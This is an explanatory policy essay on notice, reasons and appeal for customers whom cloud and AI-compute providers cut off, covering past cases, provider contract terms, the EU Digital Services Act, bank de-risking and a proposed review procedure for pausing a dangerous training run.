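Some European developers are trying to own more of the computing hardware they use. The French company Mistral announced in 2025 that it would install 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre south of Paris. An American cloud provider could not switch those chips off. If the United States stopped exports to France, the chips would keep working, but Mistral would have trouble replacing them with the next generation.

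## Notice, reasons and appeal for customers who are cut off

A customer that can replace its supplier within a week may not need an appeal. One that would wait months for other chips depends on how carefully the supplier decides, and on how quickly somebody can correct a mistake. Ten cut-offs between 2010 and 2026 compare as follows:

| Cut-off | Who decided, and on what basis | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | When service returned |
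|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, for breach of its terms | None mentioned | Public statement | None mentioned | Never, but WikiLeaks quickly moved |
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Cloudflare, at its sole discretion | None mentioned | Blog post | None mentioned | Never, but a competitor took the site |
| Parler, 2021 | AWS, for breach of its use policy | Just under 31 hours | Email | A court, which ruled ten days after the shutdown | Never. Another host took about five weeks |
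| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Cloudflare, as an exception to its policy | None mentioned | Blog post | None | Never, but other suppliers brought it back |
| State-linked AI accounts, 2024–26 | OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, under their policies | None mentioned | Public summaries | None mentioned | Some users opened new accounts |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic, as a business decision | Less than five days | Press interview | None mentioned | Within weeks |
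| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None reported | The sanctions | A court in Delhi | Within days |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, for breach of its terms | About a week before the announcement | Partial | Microsoft judged the ministry's reply itself | No return reported |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The Secretary of War, under supply-chain laws | Three-day ultimatum | In full only after Anthropic sued | Two federal courts | The exclusion still stands |
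| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | The Commerce Department, under export controls | 90-minute ultimatum, then an order with immediate effect | No specific details | Negotiation with the same officials | After 19 days |

The suppliers gave reasons more often than they gave notice, and none is known to have offered an independent appeal. Only three of the ten cut-offs ended with full restoration. Nayara went to court, Windsurf found a buyer other than OpenAI, and Anthropic negotiated with the officials who had stopped it.

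Notice also depended on who the customer was. Microsoft gave Israel's defence ministry several days' notice and a chance to answer a charge of mass surveillance, but mentioned neither notice nor a chance to respond when it and OpenAI closed the accounts of suspected hackers. There is a good reason not to warn hackers, who could then hide evidence, but people wrongly suspected of hacking get no warning either.

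### What the standard contracts promise

Most customers who want to challenge a cut-off have to start with their contract. The standard terms of the three largest providers differ. The Microsoft column describes the Online Subscription Agreement, one of several contracts for Azure. This agreement dates from 2019 and was still on Microsoft's website in September 2026.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
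|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before suspension | Can arrive at the same moment | 24 hours to correct a policy violation, with broad exceptions | Yes, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once |
| Extent of suspension | All or part of the service | All or part of the service | The minimum necessary part |
| Reasons | Not promised | On request, unless the law forbids it | Not promised |
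| Customer's data | No promised retrieval period after termination for cause | Access normally ends with the agreement | Microsoft may delete it if the problem remains after 60 days |
| Limit on most damages | A year's fees | A year's fees | A year's fees |

Customers can't fully rely on Google's 24-hour period. Section 3.3 of Google's terms forbids any use that violates the acceptable use policy, and section 4.2 lets Google suspend a customer immediately for breaching section 3.3. Read literally, these clauses let Google skip the 24 hours for every policy violation. A court might hesitate to make the deadline meaningless, but section 4.2 applies "notwithstanding" the 24-hour rule, which favours Google. Parler lost its 30-day period because of a similar pair of clauses.

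Google has an internal appeal process. According to its *Policy violations FAQ*, algorithms look for suspicious projects and Google emails the owner a warning, though in a security emergency it may suspend the project first. A member of staff answers appeals within two business days. In *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*, the owner of SSLMate, a small company that manages website security certificates, describes appealing on a Friday. On Sunday, before two business days had passed, Google sent an automated email saying it had suspended SSLMate's access completely. Google restored access on Monday, after the owner's post reached the front page of a popular technology forum, and gave no explanation.

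If the provider won't restore service, a customer can seek an order requiring it to. Under Google's terms, most disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. AWS now requires most disputes with its American customers to go to arbitration, so a company in Parler's position would probably go before a private arbitrator instead of a judge. The arbitrator can order AWS to restore service, and the arbitration association's rules allow an emergency arbitrator to be appointed within about a business day. That is faster than the ten days Parler waited, but the customer would still have to show that AWS had acted unreasonably or outside the contract.

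Compensation is harder to get, because all three contracts exclude lost revenue. Suppose an AI start-up pays $1 million a month for chips and earns $200,000 a day. If its provider suspended it by mistake for ten days, it would lose $2 million in sales. The cap on damages would be about $12 million, but the start-up could normally recover none of the $2 million. AWS also excludes liability for the service being unavailable, and pays no service credits for a suspension. Its customers in the EU have a better claim if AWS was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, because the limits then don't apply.

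Providers can change these terms. In October 2024, Google added a clause on generative AI abuse that lets it record a customer's prompts when its safety tools detect a possible violation. In September 2026, it widened its right to suspend customers who might not pay, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks contract changes. Google's standard terms do not apply to customers that have negotiated their own agreements.

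### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives some customers a right to be told why they were cut off, whatever their contract says. It covers hosting services, which store information for their customers. Coimisiún na Meán's *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish regulator, lists cloud providers as hosting services.

Under Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), a host that suspends or terminates a customer over illegal or forbidden content must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to cover:

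- the facts the host relied on, and whether somebody had reported the customer
- whether the host used automated tools to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the customer allegedly broke, and why the content breaks it
- how the customer can challenge the decision

The host can provide all this when it cuts the customer off, so Article 17 requires reasons but no advance warning. It also applies only when the host objects to information the customer provided, so it doesn't cover a cut-off over an unpaid bill. A dispute about AI training is harder to classify. A stored model is information, but a provider that stops an unreported training run may be objecting to how the customer is using the chips, regardless of what the files contain.

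The right to appeal is narrower still, because Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, and not to small ones. These platforms must handle complaints free of charge, and qualified staff must be involved in the decisions. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. The platform pays that body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses usually doesn't have to cover the platform's costs.

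These rules apply only to platforms that spread information to the public, such as social networks, and not to cloud providers that supply a website's servers. Lawmakers were mainly concerned about the removal of public speech, and they did not want to treat a company that rents out storage as if it were publishing its customers' files. As a result, someone who loses a single post on a large social network has a better right of appeal than a company that loses all its servers.

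Extending the same procedure to cloud contracts would not help an AI developer much. The dispute body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a very complex case, and a large training run could finish in that time. The platform can also ignore the decision.

Another article requires hosts of every kind to enforce their content rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. A cloud customer could argue that a provider broke this rule by shutting down an entire account over one file.

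### Google suspends Railway by mistake

Railway hosts apps and databases for about three million users, using its own machines and servers rented from Google Cloud and AWS. On the evening of 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems suspended Railway's account, although Railway spent about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning*.

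Google did not publicly explain the decision. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had noticed a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in Railway's *Incident Report* that Google suspended many accounts at once without contacting individual customers beforehand. Both accounts could be true if Google had sent earlier warnings about suspicious activity but none about the suspension. A host like Railway is also easy to mistake for an abuser, because one of its users could be mining cryptocurrency without its knowledge.

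Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC and regained access to its account at 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Google's suspension had stopped Railway's machines and disconnected its disks, and restoring the account did not undo this. The last disks came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30. Railway then had to restart its services in stages so that a backlog of work would not overwhelm them.

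The suspension also brought down services that were not on Google's machines. Google Cloud hosted the directory that Railway used to route traffic. Railway's servers elsewhere worked from saved copies of the directory, but these began to expire at 22:35. After that, apps on AWS and on Railway's own hardware were still running, but nobody could reach them.

Railway's customers had done nothing wrong and had no contract with Google for these services. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) explains that they could not retrieve their database backups because Railway's website and control system were down too. One company made an emergency move to Microsoft Azure. In *Railway Needs a Real RCA, Not a Policy Reminder*, another customer describes projects failing during a meeting and asks whether the cause was billing, abuse or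 something else.

Railway got its account back, but its report mentions no compensation. The company accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier and decided to use Google only as a backup. Google corrected its mistake within minutes, but Railway's users still lost service for most of a night. A fast appeal therefore helps customers much less if the provider has already switched everything off.

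### Who has the right to decide

One answer is that suppliers may choose their customers. A cloud company owns its machines, and its staff may reasonably refuse to help with something they find abhorrent. The company can also act where no law applies, as Microsoft did over mass surveillance. If it is too strict, customers can go elsewhere. That last point does not hold for a developer that needs 10,000 linked chips during a shortage. The argument is also less convincing when the supplier sells a competing model, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether it refused on principle or to gain a commercial advantage.

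The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that infrastructure companies should not police what their customers publish, because a host often cannot remove one post without taking down everything around it, and because governments will use each cut-off as a precedent against people with less power. Cloudflare reported this kind of pressure after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan. Similarly, under EU law, complaints about illegal content should normally go to whoever can remove the specific item.

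This case for neutrality is weaker for AI compute. Pausing a training run affects one developer's project rather than the posts of millions of strangers. And if the danger lies in the computing itself, there may be no company closer to the problem that could act instead. Neutrality still has one clear advantage, because officials find it harder to pressure a supplier that has no power to judge its customers.

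A supplier could instead wait for a legal order before cutting off a customer. An elected legislature would then set the rule, and the customer could contest the evidence in court. But courts can be slow, and they can order a company to stop only if a law forbids what it is doing. Official decisions are not always fair either. The order against Fable 5 was legally binding, but it took effect immediately and gave Anthropic so little detail that the company asked for a proper statutory process.

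The remaining option is to let suppliers act first in an emergency, provided someone independent reviews the decision soon afterwards. American courts handle urgent disputes this way. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. The party that asked for it usually has to put up money to cover the damage if the order proves wrong.

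Critics can fairly object that a supplier will call anything an emergency. Cloudflare made an emergency exception to block Kiwi Farms three days after publishing a policy that had no such exception. EU law partly answers this objection. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the police promptly about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. But it doesn't require the police to reply, and it doesn't settle whether the host may cut the customer off in the meantime.

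Emergency action followed by review suits AI compute best of the four, but only if the supplier's power to suspend a customer without outside approval expires after a few days. An independent reviewer or a court should then have to approve any further suspension. For less urgent breaches, the case for waiting before suspending a customer is much stronger.

### Why banks drop honest customers

Penalties will affect decisions about cutting off customers, whoever makes them. The best evidence comes from banks, which have long had to screen their customers.

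Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from an account. It thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the customer is laundering money, and that missing it would lead to a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000, twice the income, so closing the account makes financial sense even though the customer is almost certainly honest. Banks call this de-risking. It tends to affect whole groups, such as charities in war zones and firms that send migrants' wages home, because checking each customer costs more than the bank earns from the account.

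In 2013 Barclays decided to stop serving many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest to serve Somalia. Dahabshiil argued that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. A High Court judge in London ordered the bank to keep the account open until trial, and in 2014 the two sides agreed on a gradual exit. Parler later asked a court for the same kind of temporary protection and was refused. Competition law may therefore help a cut-off customer when there are few other suppliers.

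Cloud providers would face similar incentives under most proposals to make them police AI. A data centre operator may lose its supply of chips if it serves a Chinese-owned company that it should have refused, but it risks no penalty for refusing a company that it could lawfully serve. Providers would find it easiest to refuse their smallest customers, and would cut off the largest developers last, even though those developers' models probably pose the greatest risks.

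Reporting rules can also conflict with fair procedure. A bank that reports suspected money laundering generally may not tell the customer, in case the customer destroys evidence. A cloud provider that had to report suspicious training runs might face the same ban, and then couldn't tell customers why they were cut off.

In the UK, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account opened since 28 April 2026, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. A law on AI compute could further protect customers by exempting a provider from penalties if it made the required checks in good faith. The provider would then risk less by serving an unusual customer.

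### A fair procedure for AI compute

A fair procedure would begin with published rules about training models. AWS's acceptable use policy, for example, contains none. A useful rule would require something the provider can check, such as notifying the government of a training run above a certain size. A rule such as "Do not train dangerous models" would leave too much to the provider's judgement.

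The next steps should depend on how urgent the problem is. The periods below are only one way to do it:

| | Ordinary breach, such as an unreported training run | Suspected immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seven days to explain or put it right | When the pause begins |
| First measure | No additional chips | Pause the run and save its current state |
| Reasons | With the first notice | Within hours |
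| Independent decision | Before any suspension | Within three days |
| Data and model weights | At least 30 days to retrieve them | The provider keeps them safe until the reviewer decides |

Termination would be the last step in both columns. A provider should also leave unrelated services running, so that a dispute about a developer's next model doesn't take its existing chatbot offline. Microsoft's promise to suspend only the minimum necessary part is a good starting point, and AWS and Google could adopt it without waiting for a law.

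The reasons should cover what Article 17 requires, and also whether any official asked for the cut-off, which the customer might otherwise never learn. A court could allow a short delay if disclosure would endanger an investigation.

A developer may be able to copy its model weights (the numbers adjusted during training) within minutes, but transferring a petabyte of training data at 10 billion bits a second takes more than nine days. Thirty days should therefore be enough for most developers. Those who can afford it should also keep a copy elsewhere. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud after an error by Google in 2024 if it had not kept a backup with another company.

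A fast review could be modelled on adjudication in the British building industry. Since the 1990s, a party to a construction dispute has been able to take it to an adjudicator, often an engineer or surveyor, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must obey the decision unless a court or arbitrator later overturns it. AI disputes would need faster decisions and reviewers who can handle secret technical evidence. But the principle suits them well, because a rough but binding decision now helps a developer that has been cut off more than a perfect one next year. Cloud providers should not choose the reviewers, since several providers compete with their customers.

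### A training run that looks dangerous

Suppose a developer is 60 days into a 90-day training run on 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. One of the developer's employees sends the cloud provider internal test results suggesting that the unfinished model could help someone make a biological weapon. The provider can confirm from its own records that a large training run is under way, but not what the model can do.

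Advance notice would be a mistake here because a developer with 24 hours' warning could copy the model to another provider many times over, and a later cut-off could not undo that. So the provider pauses the run, saves its state, blocks transfers of the weights and gives the developer its reasons within hours. If the developer already has a recent copy elsewhere, the pause achieves much less, and officials would have to alert the other suppliers.

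A false alarm that idled 10,000 B300s for three days would cost about $5.2 million at November's rental price of $7.19 an hour. Three days may also be too short to test the model properly. The dispute over Fable 5 took more than two weeks to resolve, even though the model was finished and outsiders could already use it. A two-week pause would cost about $24 million in rent, and a competitor might release its model first.

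If the model could contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion, a pause costing $24 million is worthwhile as long as it has at least a 0.24% chance of preventing that disaster. But this calculation could justify pausing every training run in the world, because anyone can imagine a large enough disaster. The reviewer therefore also needs to check whether there is specific evidence about this model. The employee's test results would probably be enough to justify a three-day pause. To extend it, the provider or the government should have to produce more evidence, such as results from independent specialists who have tested the saved copy.

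Compensation is the hardest part to get right. A provider that had to pay for every mistaken pause might ignore a genuine warning, but if nobody paid, it could pause runs too readily or use safety as an excuse to take back scarce chips. The provider could refund the rent for the idle period and, if it acted in good faith, a public fund could cover the developer's other proven losses. A provider that ignored clear evidence or gave the chips to its own researchers would pay the full cost. If officials had asked for the pause, the government would pay.
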